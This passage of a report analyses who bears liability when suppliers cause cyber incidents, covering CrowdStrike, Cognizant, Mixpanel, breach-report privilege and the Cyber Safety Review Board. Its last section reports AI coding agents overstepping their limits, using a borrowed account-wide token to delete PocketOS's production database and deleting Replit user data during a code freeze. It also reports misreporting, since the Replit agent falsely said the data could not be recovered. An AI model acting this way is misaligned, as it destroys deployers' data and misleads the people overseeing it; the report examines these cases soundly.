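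If the cap doesn't apply, Delta's own conduct matters much more. Georgia law reduces a negligence award by the injured party's share of the fault and gives nothing to a party that is at least 50 percent responsible. If a jury accepted the whole $500 million loss but found Delta 40 percent at fault for its slow recovery, Delta would receive $300 million. At 50 percent, it would receive nothing on that claim. If the cap applied, the division of fault would hardly matter, because even a small share of $500 million exceeds the cap of a few million dollars. The US Transportation Department investigated why Delta took so long to recover but closed the inquiry in June 2026 (iTnews, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*).

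Firms can also recover such losses by means other than a public lawsuit. United Airlines has been trying to collect from its cyber insurer for the same outage. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports the insurer's argument that third parties have already compensated United in full. If that is true, the final division of United's loss is quite different from what the public dispute suggested.

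Within weeks, and before any verdict, CrowdStrike committed to testing these updates more thoroughly and releasing them in stages, and it gave customers more control over when to install them. A liability cap weakens a supplier's incentive to prevent accidents, but CrowdStrike also had to worry about its share price and losing customers. These pressures are strongest after a visible failure. A hidden weakness, such as the one Andrew Harris reported at Microsoft, creates much less pressure until somebody exploits it.

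### Clorox and its contractor's help desk

Clorox, the maker of cleaning products, had paid the IT contractor Cognizant since 2013 to run its employees' help desk. In August 2023, a criminal made a series of calls to the desk, pretending to be an employee. Clorox alleges in *Clorox v. Cognizant* that the desk's staff failed to verify the caller's identity. According to Carrier Management (2025), partial transcripts in the complaint show the staff agreeing to requests for new passwords without asking for identifying details such as an employee number or a manager's name. The attack that followed disrupted Clorox's business.

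Clorox sued Cognizant for $380 million in July 2025. SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack* reported that $49 million of this was for repairing the damage and most of the rest was for lost business. Cognizant answered that Clorox had hired it for a "narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed. Cognizant also called it "shocking" that such a large company had an "inept internal cyber security system", Cyber Daily reported.

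In its first argument, Cognizant confuses the scope of its job with how well it did that job. A help desk may have no responsibility for firewalls or backups, but checking a caller's identity is part of resetting a password. If the transcripts are accurate and complete, the failure to check is the easiest failure in this section to assign to one company. Cognizant's second argument is better, because one stolen password should not let an intruder disrupt an entire manufacturer. Clorox's own controls determined how far the criminal could get, so they matter in deciding how much of the $380 million Cognizant caused.

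In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a claim that Cognizant had intentionally misled Clorox but let most of the suit proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). Clorox had also alleged breach of contract and gross negligence (TechRadar, *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*). Breach of contract is the natural claim if Cognizant had promised to follow a verification procedure, but service contracts often cap damages and exclude lost business. Clorox may therefore benefit from proving gross negligence even if it can easily prove a breach of contract.

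Delta and Clorox publicly blamed their suppliers, while Capital One never criticised Amazon and few MOVEit customers have taken Progress to court. One likely reason is that Delta and Clorox were trying to recover their own business losses. A company that has lost other people's data is usually already being sued. If it sues its supplier, the supplier will respond by listing the company's own security failures, which the consumers' lawyers can then use against it.

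### Why consumers sue the whole chain

When a supplier loses people's data, those people often can't know which company was careless, and each company may have a separate legal reason for saying they sued the wrong one. A small case against OpenAI and Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website, shows both problems. In November 2025, hackers stole data from Mixpanel, including users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details.

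OpenAI announced the breach on November 26 and stressed that it was confined to Mixpanel's systems, according to Datamation's *OpenAI Discloses Mixpanel Security Incident Affecting Some API Users* (2025). OpenAI also stopped using Mixpanel. Its notice at first described those affected as users of its API, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. On December 19, OpenAI updated the notice, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), to add that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI said it had notified everyone affected at the same time, so the correction mattered mainly to people relying on the public notice.

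On December 1, a Californian named Jon Woodard filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI and Mixpanel of breaching their duties under common law, California law and an implied contract with users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). He had dealt with OpenAI, but the hackers had broken into Mixpanel. If he had sued only OpenAI, it could have blamed its supplier, and under several-only liability he could have lost whatever share of the damages a jury assigned to Mixpanel. Suing only Mixpanel would have meant relying on a claim against a company that had promised him nothing.

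In reply, OpenAI asked the court to send the plaintiffs to individual arbitration under its terms of use, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Each user would then have to bring a separate claim in private, and a claim over a stolen email address is rarely worth a lawyer's time. Mixpanel, which had no contract with the users, argued that they had suffered no injury that allowed them to sue, and that in any case they were OpenAI's customers. Both companies' arguments could succeed, and then no court would hear the users' complaint as a group.

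The plaintiffs dropped the suit in May 2026 before responding to either motion, so the judge never ruled on them. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs can sue again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026). They may have dropped it because the stolen data was not very sensitive and their losses were hard to prove. Asking for arbitration doesn't always work as a defence, since the judge in the much larger Snowflake litigation refused the defendants' requests. But to find out whether it would work against them, people with small losses need a lawyer willing to spend years on the case.

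## What investigators could find out and publish, 2020 to 2025

Most breach lawsuits settle or end early, so courts rarely test the evidence in public. Lawyers often decide what the hacked company's investigators write down and who may read it, and what outsiders learn about the breach depends mostly on those decisions. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 percent of its investigations in 2020 (cited in Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*).

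### Why lawyers hire the investigators

A company that discovers an intrusion needs specialists to work out how the intruders got in, what they took and whether they are still there. The answers help the company repair its systems but also help anyone who sues it. US law offers two kinds of protection against having to disclose them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and courts have extended it to consultants whom a lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation.

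Neither protection covers the underlying facts. A plaintiff can still question an engineer under oath about whether a firewall was misconfigured. But an expert report that sets out each error in order would save the plaintiff months of work, and the company would find it hard to disown in front of a jury.

After a breach, companies therefore tend to call a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators. Insurers encourage this. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that the emergency number on a cyber insurance policy often connects the caller directly to a law firm. After other kinds of accident, companies usually call a lawyer only when they have a specific legal question or expect a claim.

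### The order to hand over Capital One's report

The best-known test of this arrangement came from the lawsuits over Capital One's 2019 breach. *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, gives the facts. The bank had signed a contract in 2015 with Mandiant, an investigation firm then owned by FireEye, to get help quickly in an emergency. Under the latest work order, from January 2019, Mandiant would investigate any incident and write a final report.

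After confirming the breach in July 2019, the bank retained the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later, the bank, Debevoise and Mandiant signed a new agreement. It covered the same services on the same payment terms, but Mandiant would now take direction from Debevoise and deliver its report to the lawyers. Under an addendum, Mandiant would also test the bank's systems by trying to break into them.

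Mandiant finished the report in September. It went first to Debevoise, then to the bank's legal department, its directors, four regulators, its accountant and about 50 employees. Capital One paid for the work first from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget. It later relabelled the payments from that budget as legal expenses.

The plaintiffs asked for the report, and Capital One claimed work-product protection. On May 26, 2020, Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered the bank to hand it over. Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order on June 25. The test they applied has two parts, and the company has to satisfy both:

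1. Litigation was a real likelihood, and not merely a possibility, when the document was created.
2. The document would not have existed in essentially the same form without that litigation.

Capital One easily met the first part, since a breach on this scale was bound to lead to lawsuits, but it failed the second. The bank argued that an ordinary business investigation would have focused on repairs, but the services in the old and new agreements were identical. Judge Trenga concluded that the bank had arranged to get through its lawyers the information it had already contracted to get directly. The report's wide distribution supported his view that the bank needed it for business and regulatory reasons.

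The order gave the plaintiffs the report under the court's confidentiality rules, so other AWS customers learned nothing from it. It had a larger effect on how companies handled later breaches. Capital One had warned that companies would either stop keeping investigators on call or hire an unfamiliar firm after each breach. Judge Trenga replied that they could protect their reports by using different vendors, different instructions or separate teams.

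He discussed two earlier cases in which companies kept breach reports confidential. Target did so for one report after running two investigations, one for its lawyers and one to find out how its breach had happened. In a case against the credit bureau Experian, the judge protected a Mandiant report partly because Experian had not given the full version to its own incident response team. A company can therefore strengthen its legal position by withholding the findings from the people best placed to act on them.

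### Reports that nobody writes

Many lawyers went further than Judge Trenga had suggested and stopped asking for reports. The best evidence comes from Schwarcz and colleagues, who interviewed lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others in 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022. The researchers contacted all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of 24 published insurance panels, which are insurers' lists of pre-approved lawyers. They also approached other known specialists and people whom interviewees recommended. They took notes during the interviews, which lasted 30 to 60 minutes, because recording made participants uncomfortable, and later sent participants a summary to check.

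None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases. One lawyer obtained written reports about 75 percent of the time before the Capital One ruling, and went without them at least 75 percent of the time afterwards. Several lawyers said they avoided reports because a court cannot order a company to produce a document that does not exist.

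The lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One gave the hypothetical example of an investigator who recommends nine security improvements to a client. If the client makes only three and an intruder later exploits one of the remaining gaps, the list becomes evidence of negligence. Lawyers therefore often ask investigators to give advice orally. Investigators said this works badly because reading out 7,000 internet addresses to block is impractical, and the employee who hears the advice may soon leave. An IT director also loses a document that could persuade senior managers to pay for repairs.

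When investigators do write a report, lawyers edit it. One lawyer's guidelines forbade adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to describe a server as vulnerable.

Some lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the company had defended itself well. When lawyers choose this way, the worst failures are the least likely to be documented, although other companies could learn the most from them. Insurers and regulators also see less, because lawyers often refuse to share written findings with them for fear that the findings will lose their legal protection.

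The study cannot show how common these practices are nationally, as its authors acknowledge. Its most striking percentages are individual estimates from memory, and investigators have a commercial interest in writing reports. The researchers did not measure whether companies without reports later suffered more breaches. But the central finding, that lawyers discourage written reports, comes from lawyers describing their own advice, and they had little reason to invent it.

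### The case for confidentiality

The lawyers also have reasonable arguments. A company has to tell its lawyers the damaging facts to get sound advice on whom it must notify and how soon. Early theories about a breach are often wrong, and employees will be slower to share them if they could be used in court. Some lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that investigators often copied recommendations from one client's report to the next and used them to advertise more services. A jury might still treat a company's failure to follow these recommendations as carelessness.

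Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) argue that weakening privilege exposes the victims of cybercrime to further risk. Their main example is the SEC's demand that Covington & Burling, a law firm that hackers had broken into, name the clients whose files the hackers might have seen. In 2023 a judge ordered the firm to hand over seven names. The dispute wasn't over a technical report, but it gives hacked firms another reason to tell the authorities as little as possible.

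Interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that the existing privilege causes much of the distortion in breach investigations, because companies get it only by involving lawyers and restricting who sees the findings. Privilege is often defended on the ground that companies would not investigate properly without it, and Schwarcz and colleagues agree that fear of disclosure distorts investigations. They propose a new privilege for all work done in response to a breach, whether or not a lawyer directs it. A company would keep the privilege even if it shared the findings with insurers, regulators or suppliers.

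In exchange, companies would have to disclose more of the evidence. In the most ambitious version, an independent technology provider would copy server logs and disk images after a serious breach and make them available to plaintiffs. The payment card industry already requires a certified investigator to establish the facts of a breach. Plaintiffs would get the evidence, and the company could discuss its mistakes candidly. But raw logs are hard to interpret, so people with small claims would need expensive experts to replace the report they could no longer obtain. The paper suggests software that partly automates reports on the evidence, which would reduce this cost but not remove it.

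### The Cyber Safety Review Board

A public investigator avoids some of these problems because it does not work for the hacked company. President Joe Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021 and told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, ProPublica reported. Its members, who took their seats in February 2022, came from federal agencies and private companies. Robert Silvers, an undersecretary at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), was chair, and a Google security executive was vice chair.

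The board had little power. It had no full-time staff or dedicated funding, according to Today's General Counsel's *Cyber Safety Review Board Refused To Investigate SolarWinds*. It could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) explains that only the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA could assign it an incident.

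The board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack. It first studied a flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in many programs, and then the hacking group Lapsus$. DHS said that government and industry had already "closely studied" SolarWinds. That was a weak reason, because the public did not yet know of Andrew Harris's warnings inside Microsoft. If the board had asked Microsoft when the company first knew of the login weakness, it might have uncovered those warnings before ProPublica did, although Microsoft could have declined to answer.

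In *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, Wheeler called the Log4j report clear and helpful but argued that the board should examine more consequential events. Log4j was also politically easier to investigate, because volunteers maintained it and a critical report threatened no large company. A SolarWinds review would have had to examine both Microsoft, a major government supplier, and DHS itself, whose network the intruders had entered.

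### The Exchange Online intrusion

The board's third review did examine Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The breach affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*.

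The hackers forged proof of login, as the SolarWinds intruders had done, but this time the signing key belonged to Microsoft instead of a customer. No customer could have guarded or replaced it, so Microsoft could not plausibly blame a customer for the theft. The State Department discovered the intrusion from detailed activity logs that Microsoft provided only to customers on a more expensive plan.

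In its April 2024 report, the board concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened" and blamed Microsoft's corporate culture for giving too little priority to security. It also found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. This comparison helps in judging fault because it shows that the missing precautions were practical at a similar scale.

In September 2023, Microsoft published a blog post giving what it believed was the likely root cause of the intrusion. It admitted to the board that November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 12, 2024, when the board was finishing its review, according to the board's findings quoted in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024). For six months, other companies could have based their precautions on the wrong cause. Microsoft still did not know how the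 hackers had obtained the key, and the board could not establish it either.

Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge. In November it launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. After the board's report, it expanded the programme, tied part of senior executives' pay to security, and moved the keys that sign login tokens into more secure hardware that replaces them automatically. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its security. He had served on the board, so he knew the evidence well but also had an interest in the review's success.

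The board can take only limited credit for these changes, because Microsoft promised the free logs before DHS had announced the review and launched the initiative while the review was under way. The board more likely influenced the executive pay rule, which Microsoft announced a month after the report, saying it was acting on the board's recommendations. But Microsoft had also suffered a separate intrusion by Russian hackers in the meantime, which would have put pressure on its executives in any case.

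### Conflicts of interest and the end of the board

People who understand cloud security well enough to investigate it often work for cloud companies. A Google executive's position on the board invited suspicion because Google competes with Microsoft, and Dmitri Alperovitch became acting deputy chair for the Microsoft review. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, but had left years earlier. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, later complained that the board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

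Government members can also have conflicts of interest, because their agencies buy the products under review and may have ignored warnings about them. DHS's draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have made the board permanent but kept it within the department.

In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory boards, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The department said the dismissals would save money. One of the boards, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against US telephone and internet companies, and never finished the investigation. In February, a senior DHS official told senators that the department would reconstitute the board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In May, four senators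 asked DHS to restore the board, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025).

The seats were still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and the NSA all had failures within a week. Each organisation explained its own failure. Microsoft's preliminary account was fairly detailed, citing a hidden defect from a July repair, a surge in traffic and nearly 14 percent of capacity already out of service. The FAA was investigating its stoppage with L3Harris, the contractor whose router installation was a suspected cause. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, accepts that such explanations may be accurate but calls them self-serving and wants an independent body to check them.

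Two bills would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey introduced the first in September 2026, after AI agents broke into several organisations. It proposes an independent five-member board with subpoena power and technical staff. The board would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems and critical infrastructure, as well as near misses, without assigning legal fault (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan House bill followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). It would place a board inside CISA. Both bills are in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027.

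### What computer investigators can borrow from aviation

*What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes the board as "loosely modeled" on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. The NTSB has permanent investigators and subpoena power. It is also independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the companies.

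The law also protects the board's inquiry by barring any part of its report on an accident from being used as evidence in a damages suit over that accident. People can still sue, and the parties can use the measurements, maintenance records and similar findings in investigators' separate factual reports. But they have to hire their own experts to argue about who was at fault. This resembles the division Schwarcz and colleagues propose between evidence and analysis.

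The Cyber Safety Review Board had no comparable protection, because a president cannot change the rules of evidence by executive order. Markey's bill would stop the new board from assigning fault, but a plaintiff may still want to quote a report that describes a company's mistakes without calling them negligent. How willingly companies cooperate would depend partly on whether courts could admit such a report as evidence.

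Other features of aviation investigations could work for computer incidents. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff to an investigation but excludes their lawyers and insurers. A cloud inquiry could likewise use a provider's engineers, who know the system best. They would have a conflict of interest because they would be helping to investigate their employer's product, so the board would need staff who can check their work. The transportation secretary must also respond formally to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days. The secretary can refuse a recommendation but must publicly give reasons.

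Evidence is harder to secure after a cloud breach than after a plane crash. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, and after a crash the NTSB takes control of the wreckage. After a breach, logs may be spread across several companies' servers, and routine deletion can destroy them before anyone notices the intrusion. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, finds the same problem in state AI laws, which require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep.

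An intruder also differs from a cracked wing or a storm because the intruder can read the report and change tactics, so published findings about a breach usually stay useful for less time than aviation findings. Investigators may have to delay publication until customers have installed a fix, or leave out details that would help another attacker.

Differences between companies' networks are a weaker objection, because MOVEit, Snowflake and AWS each serve thousands of customers with largely the same product. A finding about a shared default setting could help all of those customers, much as a finding about one aircraft's rudder helps every airline that flies the model. Enforcement is the harder problem. The FAA can ground an unsafe aircraft, but no US agency has a similar general power to take unsafe software out of use.

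### Do notices, lawsuits and penalties improve security?

Researchers have studied compulsory notice more than the other two. Since 2003, every US state has passed a law requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, it could compare changes in identity theft in states with and without one. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version, with data only to 2006, had found no statistically significant effect.

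The estimate does not show that companies became more secure. People who receive a notice can cancel a card or watch their accounts, which would reduce identity theft even if breaches continued at the same rate. Many victims also never complain to the FTC or learn how the thief got their data.

In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) compared breaches before and after states passed these laws and found no meaningful reduction. This is evidence against a large effect on security, but the laws also force companies to reveal breaches they would once have hidden, so the number of known breaches can stay level while the true number falls.

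Even when a law changes what companies do, breaches may not decline. Many breach-notice laws exempt encrypted data, which gives companies a reason to encrypt it. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that used encryption, and found higher losses through internal fraud and missing equipment. Encryption does little to stop employees who already have access to the data.

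Evidence on lawsuits is mostly about who gets sued. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation*, examined more than 230 federal lawsuits filed from 2000 to 2010, as well as breaches that had not led to lawsuits. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher if people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower if the company had offered free credit monitoring. These correlations suggest that a company can reduce its legal risk fairly cheaply after a breach without improving its security, though companies that offer monitoring may differ in other ways. The study did not measure whether companies that were sued had fewer breaches afterwards.

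The sums may also be too small to change how companies behave. Romanosky (2016), in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents*, analysed about 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of its annual revenue. A company facing only that loss has little financial reason to spend heavily on prevention, even if its customers would benefit. Capital One's known payments were far larger, at $270 million, but still came to less than 1 percent of the bank's 2019 revenue of about $28.6 billion. Schwarcz and colleagues note that most breaches lead to no lawsuit or regulatory action, although they think the threat of either can still deter carelessness.

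Penalties are the hardest to assess. Regulators fine few companies and tend to choose serious cases, in which the company would probably have improved its security anyway. A simple comparison before and after the fine would therefore exaggerate its effect. Security changes can also do harm that such a comparison misses. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) found that breached hospitals took up to 2.7 minutes longer to give patients with chest pain an electrocardiogram, and that the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. They suspected that new login procedures and other repairs had slowed the staff, but they could not observe which measures each hospital had adopted.

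A stronger study would compare how security changed after a breach at companies that faced a lawsuit or penalty and at similar companies that did not. Researchers would need records of what failed, what investigators recommended and what each company then did. Many breach lawyers now keep those details out of writing.

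## Early AI agent failures with several suppliers, 2025 to mid-2026

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. The agent came from one firm, ran a model from a second, and used a credential issued by a third. There was no intruder, and nobody stole any data. The next day Crane published a long account on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which included the command the agent had used and a list of his suppliers' mistakes. He had an obvious interest in blaming others, but the firm that hosted his data replied in detail, so outsiders can reconstruct most of the incident without a lawsuit.

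### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and chose Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's model. The company kept its database with Railway, a cloud host. On April 24, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, on Railway.

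To delete the volume, the agent needed a Railway token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed almost any other action in the company's Railway account. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database with customers' live data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's backups of the volume seemed to be gone too, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

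The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their schedules from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

| Condition | Firm in control | Change that would have prevented or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A token for the whole account sat in a file the agent could read | PocketOS, which stored it, and Railway, which designed it | Store the token elsewhere or issue a narrower one |
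| The agent could send a destructive command to an outside service | Cursor, and PocketOS through its settings | Block such commands or require a person's approval |
| The model chose deletion without checking what the volume held | Anthropic, which trained it, and Cursor and PocketOS, which instructed it | A model that reliably stops and asks |
| Railway's API deleted the volume at once | Railway | Delay the deletion so that the customer can undo it |
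| Recent backups disappeared with the volume | Railway, and PocketOS, which had no recent copy elsewhere | Keep backups separately |

PocketOS's own mistakes were ordinary. An intruder who found the token could have done the same damage, and Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane says his company would never have stored the token if Railway had made clear how much the token allowed. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it gives full control.

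Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes this on Railway's behalf, pointing out that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. But he concedes that Railway's setup process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Both accounts can be true, because the options Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it can do. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion, but one created to manage the live service's domains might still have been able to delete that service's data.

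Cursor's share of the blame is harder to judge. Crane quotes Cursor documentation that advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a production system. Another safeguard, which protects files outside a project, came up in *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum about an agent that deleted a user's Documents folder. Someone who appears to work for Cursor replied that this protection covers the agent's editing tools but not terminal commands, and called the problem "a known issue". The PocketOS agent also used a terminal command, though against a remote server. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had let the agent run commands without approval, which would matter a great deal in dividing the fault between PocketOS and Cursor.

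Anthropic's share of the blame depends on why the model chose to delete the volume. Crane asked the agent and published its answer as a written confession. The answer quoted a rule against destructive commands and said the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane says the cited rules match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. This is good evidence that written rules failed to stop the agent, but weaker evidence of why it deleted the volume, because a model asked to explain a disaster writes a new text to fit the question, which may not describe the process that led to the action. Crane left Anthropic's responsibility for a later article.

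### What the firms said and changed

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible." But less than two weeks earlier, a Railway employee had told another customer that it was possible. On April 13, the user antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume through the same API call and lost a production database. The employee answered that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but that the API bypassed this safeguard.

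Railway therefore knew about the gap and had already built the remedy for another part of its product. Eleven days is a short time to change an API that customers' programs depend on, but Railway changed it within days of Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views by the end of the month, so publicity probably sped up the change. Railway wrote in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that a human "hesitates before a bad command" while an agent moves on to the next tool. The earlier case weakens this part of Railway's explanation because, by antjanlaban's account, a person had made much the same mistake.

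Cooper's later statement to ABC News put more of the blame on PocketOS. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes him as attributing the loss to a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permission and called a "legacy endpoint". The word "legacy" makes the API call sound like a forgotten leftover, but Railway's employee had cited the company's own documentation of it that month. The word "rogue" puts the blame on the agent. A California law now bars firms that developed or used an AI system from using that argument as a defence. Leib's article also mistakenly describes Cursor as Railway's product, which shows how easily outsiders can confuse the companies involved.

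Cooper said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of when he and Crane connected, and Crane confirmed it. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. But by then Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Much of the harm to the rental firms therefore came from the delay in reaching someone at Railway who could solve the problem.

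Restoring the data removed the largest potential loss, but PocketOS and its customers still bore the cost of a lost Saturday and the emergency work. Neither Crane nor Railway mentioned any compensation. Crane had contacted lawyers, but after the recovery he wrote that he loved Railway's service and wanted to help improve it. A small company that depends on its host has reason to end a dispute quickly. Insurance customers were still interested in who pays for such losses that August, when Salangsang (2026) opened *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* with the PocketOS case.

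Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting any volume, including when the request comes through the API, and delays deleting the backups as well. It also promised to make the differences between tokens clearer. The delay is an unusually clear example of learning from an incident, because it protects every customer by default and Railway says it made the change after seeing an agent delete a production database. Amazon never publicly tied its safer metadata service to the Capital One breach.

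Crane had asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would also have stopped the automated programs that customers routinely use to delete volumes. Delaying deletion lets those programs keep working, but it helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and it would not help a company whose agent had sent its data to a stranger.

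Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on its part in the loss. Crane described no new controls at PocketOS in his post or in the published parts of his ABC interview. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists him as the deployer (the party that put the agent into use) and Anthropic as a developer. Railway, the only firm known to have changed its product, fits neither label.

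### Replit's deletion nine months earlier

In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr says he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him that rolling back the database would not restore the data. He recovered it anyway, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it has done.

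Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones automatically. He also promised better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the database separation became the default in a test release. Replit now connects its agent's sessions to the development database, so changes made in those sessions do not directly alter live data. SaaStr accepted a little of the blame, admitting it had never imagined that the preview and live versions of its application shared one database.

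Replit supplied the agent, the workspace and the database, so it could hardly blame another host or toolmaker, and it could separate the agent from live data on its own. At PocketOS, three suppliers and the customer each controlled part of that separation. Railway could make deletion reversible, but it couldn't stop Cursor's agent from searching files for tokens. Two cases are too few to establish that a single supplier always responds better, but they show that a fix at one firm may not reach others. Railway still allowed instant deletion nine months after a widely reported failure of the same kind.

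### Unplanned steps and borrowed access

Unlike the older cloud breaches, in which an intruder exploited a company's mistakes, the PocketOS incident involved the company's own AI agent taking a step that nobody had asked for. This complicates a negligence claim, because a deployer can't list in advance every way an agent might try to finish a task. But the deployer can still foresee that some attempts will be harmful and limit what the agent can access.

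A human engineer who deletes a database may lose a job or a professional reputation. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that this prospect influences people before they act, and that nothing equivalent restrains an AI agent. Its developer can retrain it and its deployer can shut it down, but the firms bear the consequences. The paper mostly accepts the objection that this is equally true of autopilots and medical devices, for which the law holds people and companies responsible. It adds, however, that liability helps only if it leads the firm to install controls before the agent acts. It also recommends that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. At PocketOS, the same agent proposed the deletion, carried it out and supplied the explanation.

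The agent also acted with someone else's authority. Railway's API accepted the token as it would have from an employee's program. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists, who worried that agents often run with all the access of the person who created them. One, who worked in healthcare, pointed out that a colleague without permission to see patient records could get them by asking an agent built by someone who had it. Another feared that a company's agent might call on an outside firm's agent, which could then reach a fourth or fifth company without authorisation. The Salesloft Drift thefts showed how far attackers can get with one supplier's stolen tokens, but an agent can move through a chain of companies without any theft.

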